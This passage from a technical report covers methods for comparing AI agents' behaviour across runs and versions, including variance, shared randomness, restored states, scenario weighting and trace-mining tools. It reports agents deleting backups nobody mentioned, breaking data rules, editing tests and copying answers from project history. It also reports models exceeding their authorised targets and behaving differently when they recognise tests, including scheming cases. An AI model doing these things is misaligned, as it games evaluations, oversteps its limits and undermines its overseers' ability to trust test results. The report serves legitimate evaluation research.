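A fairly steady total can also hide a lot of change in individual tasks, because gains and losses cancel. If an agent solves a task with probability p, two runs disagree on it with probability 2p(1 − p), and the task adds p(1 − p)/N² to the variance of a score over N tasks. Assuming that the tasks vary independently, this gives

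share of tasks on which two runs disagree = 2Nσ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the score. The median in the study was 1.5 percentage points, so two runs of a typical agent would disagree on about 22% of the 500 tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied a single task in more depth in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. They asked three agent programs, each with two models, to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of the six combinations 52 times. The score was the probability that the improved program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Scores from identical runs had a typical standard deviation of 0.0107, larger than the spread of 0.0095 between the six averages. With three runs of each, the weaker of two combinations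 scored higher 28% to 44% of the time.

In 10 of these 312 runs, the agent broke the task's rules about data, for instance by training on the file reserved for evaluation. Those 10 included the seven highest-scoring runs. At that rate, someone who looked at only three runs would have about a 91% chance of seeing no violation.

Scores say little about whether an agent repeats its actions. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and sending an email, and ran each model ten times on each task. The simulated tools always gave the same reply to the same request, so they added no variation of their own. Yagubyan compared the order of the tools with this measure:

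similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one list of tools into the other) / (length of the longer list)

If one run searches the inbox, looks up a contact and sends an email, and another skips the contact, the lists differ by one edit and their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. The average over all 1,140 traces was 0.87. Arguments are the details that an agent passes to a tool. Their similarity was measured as the number of details two calls share divided by the number of distinct details across both calls. Two emails with the same recipient and subject but different texts share two of four distinct details, so their similarity is 0.5. The average was 0.69 overall and 0.52 for vague requests such as "What should I focus on this week?"

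The gap between 0.87 and 0.69 is partly due to how the measures work. Skipping one tool counts as a single edit in the first measure, but it shifts every later call by one place, so the second measure compares calls to different tools and scores them as zero. The second measure also treats "Alice" and "alice" as different. Still, the result is consistent with an agent that has learned a routine and fills in the details afresh each time. The final messages to the user matched word for word in fewer than 5% of cases.

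A behaviour label that depends only on which tools an agent uses should therefore vary less than one that depends on the details. "Deletes a backup nobody mentioned" depends on a detail, because the same deletion tool can remove a temporary file or the only copy of an archive. In Yagubyan's tasks, combinations of model and task with a very stable order of tools had a success rate of 90.2%, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Differences in arguments had no clear relation to success, but they can still matter for the office agent. Although a different search phrase often finds the same email, a different file name deletes a different file.

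### A change that could not have mattered

A study of medical diagnosis shows how easily chance can look like an effect. In *CausalOdyssey*, Chen (2026) built a system of four agents to diagnose rare diseases. One agent, the Diagnostician, ranks the possible diseases. The other three work only after the ranking is final. The Verifier checks the top diagnosis, the Interrogator proposes a further test and the Narrator writes a summary.

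Chen removed each of these three agents in turn and reran the system on 624 patients, with a shortlist of either 10 or 30 diseases. None of the three can affect the ranking, so the share of patients with the correct disease in first place should not have moved. It changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Agent removed | Shortlist of 10 | Shortlist of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | −1.28 | −1.76 |
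| Narrator | +2.40 | +0.80 |
| Interrogator | +0.80 | +0.16 |

The changes came from the Diagnostician, which ran again each time at a temperature of 0.3. With the longer shortlist, 57 patients had a different outcome after the Verifier was removed, and the Diagnostician had given different scores for all of them. None of the six changes was statistically significant, although the largest came close (p = 0.063). Someone who compared only the percentages would have concluded that the Narrator makes diagnoses worse.

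Chen had in effect run the Diagnostician against itself. The experiment works as a check because it is clear from the design that the removed parts come too late to affect the result. Testers who remove a line from a prompt or take away a tool have no such guarantee, so they need to measure separately how much the result varies between runs of the unchanged system.

### Running a system against itself

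McNemar's test already allows for chance differences between runs. Two runs of the new office model might differ in 14 scenarios on whether the model deletes a backup, but those differences would probably split fairly evenly between the two runs, unlike the 10 to 1 split between the new model and the old one.

Many other ways of comparing traces make no such allowance, including the count of 696 divergences in the audit of agent skills. Only comparing runs of the same system can show how many divergences would appear without any skill.

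The testers also test the procedure. Suppose they run the old office model twice on the same 100 scenarios, call one set "system" and the other "baseline", and process both in the usual way. With 40 labels and a threshold of 5%, they should get about two flags at most. If they get ten, the two sets probably differ for some reason other than chance, such as a model update or leftover files.

Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) used this check in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*. They compared 60 pairs of agents that ran in the same agent program and solved almost the same share of tasks, but used different models. They described each agent with six measures, such as the number of actions, the share of actions spent exploring and the number of test runs. They counted a measure as different if the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. To see how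 often chance would produce such a result, they repeatedly split a single agent's runs into two random halves and compared the halves in the same way.

| Measures that differ | Two halves of the same agent | Two different agents |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 30.5% | 100% |
| At least two | 6.4% | 100% |
| At least three | 0.8% | 96.7% |

A difference in one measure is weak evidence that two systems differ, since two runs of the same agent differ in at least one measure almost a third of the time. That rate is roughly what one would expect, because six independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm about 26% of the time. A difference in three measures almost never arises by chance. Testers can set their own flagging rule by trying it on pairs of runs from the same system and tightening it until it rarely flags a difference.

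Estimating the variation between runs takes more runs than people tend to allow. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) ran each baseline three times before judging any changes to it, which is better than most studies do. But a standard deviation estimated from three runs is very rough. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to more than six times it.

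Once testers have a reasonable estimate, they can work out how many runs they need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ between two average scores at the 5% level, the number of complete runs on each side is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

With the median σ of 1.5 points in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, detecting a difference of 2 points takes 9 runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and detecting a difference of 1 point takes 36. For the flight-delay task, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated that they would need about 39 to 113 runs on each side to confirm the differences they saw between agent programs.

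### Giving both systems the same luck

Besides doing more runs, researchers can reduce the influence of luck on the difference between the system and the baseline by giving both the same random draws. Simulation researchers call this technique "common random numbers". Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, applied it to language models by giving the samplers of two models the same random numbers.

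For a given scenario, let X be 1 if the system shows a behaviour and 0 if it does not, and let Y be the same for the baseline. Then

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the same random numbers tend to produce the behaviour in both systems. It is zero for independent runs, so shared randomness reduces the variance by 2 Cov(X, Y). Sharing changes only which runs the testers pair up. The average of X − Y stays the same because each system still produces each behaviour as often as before.

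Suppose that the system's next token is "delete" with probability 0.7 and "keep" with probability 0.3, while the baseline's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. If they sample independently, they disagree with probability 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46. Now suppose they share a single random number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each outputs "delete" if the number is below its own probability of "delete" and "keep" otherwise. Both output "delete" if the number is below 0.6 and "keep" if it is above 0.7, so they disagree only if it falls between 0.6 and 0.7, which has probability 0.1.

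| | Independent draws | Shared draw |
|---|---|---|
| Only the system deletes | 28% | 10% |
| Only the baseline deletes | 18% | 0% |
| Rate difference | 10 points | 10 points |
| Variance of X − Y | 0.45 | 0.09 |

The variance falls to a fifth, so the testers need a fifth as many scenarios for the same precision. To have an 80% chance of a significant result in McNemar's test, they would need about 360 scenarios with independent draws and about 80 with shared draws.

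Real models choose among many thousands of tokens, and a single threshold no longer works. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, used a sampler that gives each token t a random bonus g(t) and picks the token with the highest total:

next token = the t with the largest value of log p(t) + g(t)

If the bonuses follow a Gumbel distribution, each token t wins with probability p(t). Two models that share the bonuses will usually pick the same token if their probabilities are similar. If the baseline picks "delete" when its probability is 0.6 and the only other token's is 0.4, a system with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 will always pick "delete" too, because the odds of "delete" have risen.

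In one test, Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared two Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about computer science. Shared randomness gave the same precision with 40% fewer samples. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models, such as a model and a compressed copy of it. It was close to zero for very different models, because their answers did not depend on the random numbers in the same way.

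Shared randomness also changes what some common statistics mean. In the table, the share of scenarios in which only the baseline deletes drops from 18% to zero, although neither system has changed. How often one system "beats" another therefore depends on how the testers drew the random numbers. Corvelo Benz and colleagues construct a case in which one of three models ranks last with independent draws and first with shared ones. The rate difference doesn't have this problem.

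Like the ALE method for rare mistakes, the technique requires access to the next-token probabilities and, in its simple form, two models with the same token vocabulary. Testers must also control the sampler, which rules out most hosted models. The technique would suit a comparison of two prompts for the same open model.

Long runs probably weaken the benefit further. Once two runs differ by a token, the models read different text, and the shared random numbers affect different decisions. Even if two models disagreed on only one token in a thousand, they would have a 37% chance of still agreeing after 1,000 tokens, and agents often write far more than that. The savings of 40% and 75% come from questions with one-token answers, so they don't indicate how much a tester would save with an agent that works for an hour. The benefit of sharing randomness in the agents' environment may last longer.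 For example, if a simulated tool fails at random, testers can make the third call to it fail for both agents, whatever the agents have written by then.

When testers run the same system twice to measure how much its behaviour varies by chance, they should use different random numbers for each run. With the same random numbers and deterministic serving, the two runs would be identical, and the system would seem never to vary. A pair of runs with shared random numbers is still useful for checking that the sharing works.

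### Restarting from a saved state

To study one particular deletion, testers can save the situation just before it and let both models continue from there, which removes all the variation from earlier in the run. This only works if the restored copy matches the original, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that a plausible check can miss a serious fault.

They used a simulated environment in which tools fail at random, with a probability of 5% or 20%. A fixed script replaced the language model, so the model could not add variation. They saved 24 states and confirmed each restored copy with a hash, a short fingerprint of the saved data. Then they compared how the copies and the original, or "live", run continued.

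With the same seed, five copies of each of the 24 states always agreed with one another. They differed from the live run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Unrelated random numbers would have produced about as many mismatches.

The cause was the stream of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. The live run had already used part of the stream by the time of the save, but each copy started again from the beginning. The copies therefore got the same numbers as one another, but different numbers from the live run as it continued. The difference did not show up in the hash because the saved data did not include the position in the stream.

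| How the second continuation began | Mismatches with the live run, 5% failures | Mismatches with the live run, 20% failures |
|---|---|---|
| New run from the start, same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Recorded steps repeated up to the saved point | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copy, same seed | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Restored copy with the position in the stream | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Chatzi and colleagues had run into the same problem with text. If a model resumes a half-written answer with the original seed, its sampler restarts the random sequence from the beginning, so their method stores the state of the random number generator at every token.

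Checking the final result would not have exposed the fault either, because the script retried every failed call until it succeeded, so the final grade was the same in all cases. A real agent might try another tool or give up after a failed call, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test how much the mismatches would affect one. In a second environment, copying saved database files back had no effect because the program kept using a version in its memory. The program gave no error message, and only a direct comparison of the data revealed the problem.

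Researchers should compare at least one restored copy with the live run, not just with other copies. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue for publishing the measured rate of agreement, which was not reported for any of the earlier restart methods they reviewed.

Exact agreement may be impossible with a hosted model. Researchers sent repeated requests to one such model with the same seed, and none of four comparable calls gave the same answer twice. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls did. Four calls are too few to generalise much about hosted models. Where exact replay fails, testers can run many continuations of each model from the same saved state and compare how often the behaviour occurs. They should also check that the behaviour occurs about as often in unedited continuations from the restored state as in continuations of the original.

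A saved state also lets testers keep the files as they are and change only what the agent reads about its past. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish four such changes:

- correcting earlier mistakes in the record;
- attributing the same text to a different source, such as the user instead of the agent;
- replacing the record with neutral text of the same length;
- inserting an error that never happened.

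They cite an experiment in which Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues gave models the same false statements, word for word, but varied the apparent source. Models explicitly corrected a statement 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or a memory than when it seemed to come from their own reasoning.

For the office agent, the testers could restore the drive to its state just before the deletion, run each model 50 times from there, and compare how often each deletes the backup. This would answer a narrower question than the original comparison, because the new model created that situation through its own earlier steps and the old model might never have got into it. Correcting the record has a similar limit. If the new model has already moved the wrong files, a record corrected to show that it moved the right ones no longer matches the drive.

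## Which scenarios should both systems be run on?

The office testers' conclusion that the new model deletes unmentioned backups more often than the old one applies only to scenarios like those they wrote. If every drive had had plenty of free space, perhaps neither model would have deleted anything. A comparison supports conclusions about other situations only to the extent that they resemble the scenarios it used.

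The average rate difference depends on the mix of scenarios. If scenarios of type k make up a share wₖ of the set, and the rate difference on them is Δₖ, then

average difference = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + …

Changing the shares can shrink or enlarge the average even though neither system has changed. It can also reverse the result if the differences have opposite signs.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gives an idea of how much the choice of prompts can affect a comparison. It scored 14 models for safety, from 0 to 1, on an older set of prompts and a modernised one, using the same judge and scoring rule. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.20 lower on the modernised prompts, while Llama 3.3 70B scored slightly higher, so the difference between the two changed by more than 0.20. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ranked 26 small language models on five sets of safety tests and found that a model near the top of one ranking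 could be much lower in another.

### Five hundred prime numbers

A 2023 dispute shows how the choice of scenarios can make a change of habit look like a loss of ability. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One task was a set of 500 questions about whether a number, such as 17077, is prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. In *Fortune*, Confino (2023) reported that ChatGPT's accuracy on "a simple math problem" had fallen from 98% to 2%.

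Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so the correct answer was always yes. They tested the same models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. These numbers were in the same range as the originals and had no factor below 30, so a model couldn't get the answer from the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called a number prime, while the June version almost always called it composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction.

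Chen and his co-authors measured the results for primes in the table below. The other columns show what would follow if each model were only guessing, and therefore labelled composite numbers prime as often as it labelled primes prime.

| Model | Correct on primes (measured) | Correct on composites (if guessing) | Correct on an equal mix (if guessing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 2.4% | 50% |
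| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 97.6% | 50% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 7.4% | 92.6% | 50% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | 13.2% | 50% |

The last column is always 50% because a model that answers "prime" with probability q, whatever the number, has an accuracy of ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½. This agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that all four models were about equally bad. In one transcript, the March version of GPT-4 listed every prime it should have tested as a divisor of 19997, then wrote that none of them divided it, without doing any of the divisions.

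The original comparison still detected a real change. The two versions of GPT-4 differed by about 95 percentage points in how often they answered that the number was prime. The June version had also stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average answer shrank from 821 characters to about 4. The mistake was to treat the change as a loss of mathematical ability, which can't be measured with scenarios that all have the same right answer.

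Testers of the coding agent could make the same mistake. If the program is at fault in every scenario, an agent that never edits tests will appear to have good judgement. The testers should add scenarios in which the test is out of date and the right response is to edit it.

### Whether it happens and how often

One well-documented run is enough to show that a system can do something, however provocative the scenario. But testers who want to estimate how often the system does it in use need scenarios that represent that use.

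OpenAI, for example, tested whether a model that faces a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. It based the test on a known incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. This is good evidence that the older model can behave this way and that the newer one is less inclined to in this situation. It doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in half of its ordinary work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

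A new model can improve by failing in fewer scenarios, or by failing less often in the scenarios where it still fails. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, reports the two separately. It runs each model four times on each combination of task and agent program. Qwen3.8-27B caused no harm on 310 combinations where its predecessor, Qwen3.5-27B, had caused some, and the reverse happened on only five. On the 388 combinations where both models caused harm at least once, the average share of harmful runs fell from 96.1% to 76.2%.

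Four harmless runs are weak evidence that a scenario has become safe, because a model that causes harm in a quarter of its runs has a 32% chance of causing none in four.

### Lists, searches for trouble and records of use

The simplest source of scenarios is a list the designers write themselves. They can cover every behaviour they are worried about, but not one that nobody has thought of. For instance, with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began to use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if they had run a search, which the company calls "calculator hacking". A list written before that release is very unlikely to have included it.

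Testers can also collect real requests that earlier led a model to misbehave, as OpenAI did with its "Challenging Prompts". *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares these prompts with a random sample of real use. GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers to 15.9% of the challenging prompts in the category "hate", but such answers made up 0.038% of its replies in real use, a rate about 400 times lower.

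An inflated rate would matter less if it at least moved in the right direction. In the category "violent wrongdoing", it didn't:

| Scenarios | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Challenging prompts | 1.8% | 4.1% |
| Random sample of earlier real use | 0.026% | 0.014% |
| Real use after release | 0.035% | 0.020% |

For the random sample, the researchers took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They looked at 13 cases in which a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. The random sample predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties, because neither model gave an unsafe answer to any challenging prompt about extremism. Only the random sample was right in five cases,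 and only the challenging prompts were right in none (McNemar's test, p = 0.06). These cases make the random sample's advantage plausible but don't firmly establish it.

The method also has to be compared with a simple forecast that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than that forecast in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. It did better where rates actually changed, beating the forecast in 8 of 11 categories. Its worst error was to predict 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies when the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between their test environment and the real one. Using conversations with an older model mattered less and would alone have caused at most about a 2.5-fold error.

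To turn this into a paired comparison, testers can let both the old and the new model continue each conversation. This is harder for agents because their environment has to be recreated, and a record of an office agent's work doesn't include the drive as it was that day. The researchers used a language model to imitate the replies of tools on about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI staff. They gave it the original record, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past replies and read-only access to network services. When another model compared real and simulated continuations, it picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6%.

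Testers outside the company cannot access such records. Estimates based on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent private data.

### Building tests from real sessions

Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceDance*, searched records of real use for trouble. They had 252,557 sessions from six weeks: 75,076 from Claude Code and 177,481 from OpenClaw, an agent that people use mainly for messages, scheduling and similar work. A tester describes an unwanted behaviour in words, and TraceDance builds a set of tests for it:

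1. It picks a search program from a catalogue, or has a language model write a new one, to find signs of the behaviour in the traces.
2. A cheaper model reads the matches and confirms the real cases.
3. The software cuts each trace just before the agent misbehaved. If the test is about how an agent responds to an error, the error stays in and the response is left out.
4. The model under test reads everything before the cut, apart from the original model's reasoning, and writes the next turn.
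5. Three models score that turn from 0 to 5 against written criteria, and it passes with an average of at least 4.

Testers don't have to rebuild the user's environment, because the software never carries out the actions in that turn. But they can't see what the agent would have done next, so an agent that sensibly begins by gathering information may fail the test.

TraceDance produced 107 benchmarks with 4,125 test cases. Two human reviewers checked a sample of 100 cases, and in 84 of them both agreed that the original agent had shown the behaviour in question. Nine recent models passed an average of 26.7% of the tests.

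One behaviour that the researchers requested in a further trial, changing a test's expected value to match faulty output, is almost the same as the coding agent's. The search program matched 305 sessions. The cheaper model checked 60 candidates and confirmed 10, which became test cases. These numbers can't be used to estimate how common the behaviour is, because the researchers asked for at most ten cases and the program finds only what its rules describe. For another behaviour, falsely reassuring a user that a problem had been solved, the program found 42 of the 67 cases that a model had found by reading sessions directly. The missed cases included some in which the user reported a problem but no tool gave an error.

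The pass rate isn't a frequency either, as Min and colleagues acknowledge, because every case starts at a point where an agent actually misbehaved. In 57.0% of failed responses, the model also avoided the unwanted behaviour but didn't do everything the criteria required. Only about 28% of all responses showed the unwanted behaviour.

If the test cases come from the old agent's own failures, testers should run both agents on them afresh. Some of those failures were bad luck, so the new agent would look better than the recorded runs even if the two were equally good. Even with fresh runs, the cases may favour the new agent if they exploit a weakness peculiar to the old one. Most of TraceDance's cases came from ByteDance's Doubao Seed models, and a later Doubao model did only 0.9 percentage points worse on those cases than on the rest, relative to the other models (95% confidence interval from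 2.9 points worse to 1.1 better). That is reassuring about a successor, but TraceDance didn't test the models that had produced most of the failures.

### Scenarios that a model recognises as tests

Tests are often easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify which transcripts came from tests. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The giveaways included exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called "solution.py".

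Recognising a test matters to a comparison only if it changes behaviour, and some evidence suggests that it does. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that when Anthropic suppressed the internal features the model used to represent a situation as artificial, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, although the model remained at least as well aligned as its predecessors.

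Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. When *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* rewrote test prompts to look more like real use, models became less deceptive and refused more often. Testers also can't use how well a model detects tests to predict how detection will change its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) measured several aspects of test recognition in 37 open models, and only 1 of 15 correlations between the measures was statistically significant.

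Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, propose measuring the effect directly. They compare how often a model shows a behaviour when the same task appears in a test-like context, P_T, and in a context like real use, P_D:

ED = P_T − P_D

An average score can't reveal whether an agent behaves differently in test-like and realistic scenarios. Suppose one agent deletes backups in every test-like scenario and never in realistic ones, while another deletes them half the time in both. On an equal mix of the two kinds of scenario, both agents delete backups 50% of the time, but the first has an ED of 1 and the second an ED of 0.

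Their proposal sorts safety claims by how ED affects them. A claim that a model can do something is "stable", since a single observation supports it. A claim about how often a model does something is "degraded" if ED is substantial. A claim that a rate stays below some limit is "inverted" if ED puts the real rate above that limit. For example, if a model schemes in 5% of tests and ED is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, so a claim that the rate stays below 10% is inverted. If nobody can estimate ED, the claim is "undetermined".

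To estimate how much a test context changes the model's behaviour, the auditor gives the same version of the model a matching task in a realistic context and scores the result by the same rule. People who don't know which context is which try to tell them apart, which helps show what cues a model might use. The auditor then removes the cues one at a time to see which ones change the behaviour. Some tasks, such as competition problems, exist only as tests and have no realistic counterpart, so claims about them remain undetermined.

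Vishwarupe and colleagues applied the scheme to published cases:

| Case | Evidence | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, a benchmark for web research | Claude Opus 4.6 guessed which benchmark it was facing, found the answer key and used it | Stable as a claim about what the model can do on the benchmark, degraded as a claim about ordinary research |
| SWE-bench Verified | Internal signs that Claude recognised a test on about 26% of problems, compared with under 1% of real conversations | Undetermined |
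| A test of destructive coding | The same signs on about 16% of problems | Possibly inverted |
| Training against scheming, by OpenAI and Apollo Research | Covert actions increased when researchers suppressed the model's reasoning about being tested | At risk of inversion |

None of these cases was replayed in realistic conditions, so the classifications are reasons for caution rather than measured effects. The scheming case has the strongest evidence, because the researchers changed the model's reasoning and saw its behaviour change.

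For a paired comparison, what matters is whether the two systems have the same ED. Since P_T = P_D + ED for each of them,

difference in tests = difference in use + (ED of the system − ED of the baseline)

The effect of being tested cancels out if both systems react to it in the same way, but it may not if the baseline is worse at recognising tests. Suppose two office models each delete unmentioned backups in 10% of real requests. The new one detects that the drive in the test is artificial and deletes only 2%, while the old one doesn't detect this and still deletes 10%. The comparison then shows an improvement of 8 percentage points that doesn't exist in real use.

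Real pairs can be unequal in this way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model does better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment, but also mentions being tested much more often than earlier models. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects of this test recognition on behaviour, so it probably doesn't explain most of the improvement.

Developers may have to discard a test if the model often recognises it as one. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said it didn't report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three families of extreme scenarios, including blackmail, because the model often said that they looked like tests. A better option is to include scenarios that could occur in exactly the same form in real use. Zvi argues in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that Sonnet 4.5 improved on such scenarios too, which suggests that recognising tests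 wasn't the main reason for its better results.

### Fixing, separating and weighting the scenarios

Testers should fix the scenarios and the method for calculating the baseline's results before the first run. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 in advance and revised them before seeing the outcomes. They later found a mistake in their calculation for the challenging prompts. Correcting their errors raised the p-value for the comparison from 0.006 to 0.047, and they no longer describe that result as confirmatory.

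Evaluators should keep some scenarios secret until the end, so that they can check whether flagged behaviour also appears in new scenarios and developers can't tune a system to the test. This includes realistic scenarios, because a model can learn to behave well on a known set of them.

Testers should report results by type of scenario as well as overall, since opposite changes can cancel out. Chen and colleagues tested both versions of GPT-3.5 on 100 questions that a model should not answer. The newer version answered 8% of them when asked plainly, up from 2%, and 96% when the researchers added a well-known prompt for getting around safeguards, down from 100%. The average barely moved, from 51% to 52%. With only 100 questions, though, both changes could be due to chance.

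To estimate a difference in actual use, testers can weight each type by its expected share of requests. Suppose the office testers' 100 scenarios were of three types:

| Request | Scenarios | Share of real use | New model deletes a backup | Old model deletes a backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make room on a full drive | 40 | 2% | 25% | 5% |
| Tidy a folder | 30 | 18% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| File documents or answer email | 30 | 80% | 0% | 0% |

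The unweighted difference is the 9 percentage points they originally found. Weighted by use, it is 0.02 × 20 + 0.18 × 3.3 + 0.80 × 0, or about 1 point. Both numbers are correct, but only the weighted one estimates how much more often users will lose a backup.

The weights should come from recent records, because rates of misbehaviour typically varied more while a single OpenAI model was in use than they did between one model and the next.

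The weighted estimate is also much less certain than it looks. Seeing no deletions in thirty routine requests is compatible with a true deletion rate of up to 9.5%. If the new model's rate were that high and the old model's were zero, routine requests alone would add 7.6 points to the difference. A set of scenarios that is good at provoking deletions can therefore give a poor estimate of how often they happen. Testers who want that estimate should use most of their extra runs for routine requests.

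## Can a comparison find differences nobody thought to look for?

The office testers settled on 40 behaviour labels before their first run. If the new model had also begun forwarding emails to outsiders, and no label covered this, their comparison would have missed it however many scenarios they ran.

Asking a language model to report anything suspicious in the traces doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action from a coding agent's trace. The agent had run "git log", which lists past changes to a project, and the list happened to contain the official solution to its task. Claude called this "a routine investigation step", but recognised the problem immediately once the researchers described the trick. This is a single example, and the mistake is understandable because programmers run the command all the time.

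The command was suspicious partly because other agents on the same tasks used it much less. An open-ended search looks for any such difference between groups of traces, and people then decide which ones matter.

### Mapping what agents do

Hodoscope, the program that Zhong and colleagues built, compares traces from two or more groups, such as different models on the same benchmark. It works as follows:

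1. It splits each trace into single actions, each consisting of a tool call and the reply.
2. A language model summarises what the agent did and why, leaving out the names of files and projects. If an agent prints lines 360 to 380 of a file, the summary is "Read a range of lines from a source file / For inspecting surrounding logic".
3. A second model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
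4. A method called t-SNE places the embeddings on a two-dimensional map and tries to keep similar ones close together.
5. The program estimates how densely each group's actions cover every part of the map, and compares the groups.

For group g and a point p on the map, the comparison is

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − [1/(K − 1)] × Σ f_h(p)

Here K is the number of groups, f_g is the density of group g, and the sum covers every other group h. If three groups have densities of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.01 at some point, the other two average 0.03, so the difference for the first group is 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27. Each density adds up to 1 over the whole map, so a group doesn't stand out just because it contains more actions.

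A reviewer can look at the map, where red areas mark actions that one group takes unusually often, and click on points to read the original actions. Hodoscope also produces a ranked list. It starts with the action that has the largest density difference, then repeatedly adds the action i with the highest score:

score(i) = weight of Δ_g at i × distance from i to the nearest action already on the list

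Without the distance, the top of the list could be near-identical actions from one cluster. Actions in ordinary areas keep a small weight, so they can still appear further down.

### The flaw in Commit0

Commit0 is a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from software libraries. Its designers had left each project's history in place, so an agent could look up the original code. Nobody had reported this when Zhong and colleagues compared the 15 models with available traces. On the map for MiniMax-M2.5, one red cluster consisted of commands for reading the history. The researchers examined some of these actions and found that the agent was copying the original code from it.

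They told the maintainers, who removed the history and ran the affected models again:

| Model | Score before the repair | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

All the scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests there were 16 tasks. MiniMax-M2.5 therefore lost five of the eight tasks it had solved, and each of the other models lost two. A two-task loss could easily be chance, since repeated runs of one agent often differ by that much. The evidence for MiniMax-M2.5 is much stronger, because its traces show the copying and its running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds after the repair. MiniMax-M2.1 slowed by a similar factor. For the other three models, the size of the effect is less certain.

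The flaw raised the scores of five models but stood out in only one, and the formula helps to explain why. If four of the 14 other models had read the history as often as MiniMax-M2.5 and the other ten had never read it, the difference would have shrunk to 1 − 4/14, or 71%, of MiniMax-M2.5's own density, and all five models would have stood out equally. The other four affected models presumably read the history less often. Once a reviewer knows about such a trick, a simple text search for the command can find it in every model's traces.

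### How much reading the search saves

Zhong and colleagues measured how far down the ranked list a reviewer would have to read to reach the first clear case of misbehaviour. Besides Commit0, they used two collections with already known problems. One was ImpossibleBench, which contains coding tasks that no agent can solve honestly. They compared GPT-5's actions on these tasks with its actions on the original, solvable versions. The other came from SWE-bench, where iQuest-Coder-V1 had run with outdated software that exposed future fixes in the project history. They compared that model with four others.

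Fixed rules identified the clear cases, such as any edit to a test file in ImpossibleBench. The table gives the average position of the first clear case over ten repeats, each using a random half of the actions.

| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases as a share of actions | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
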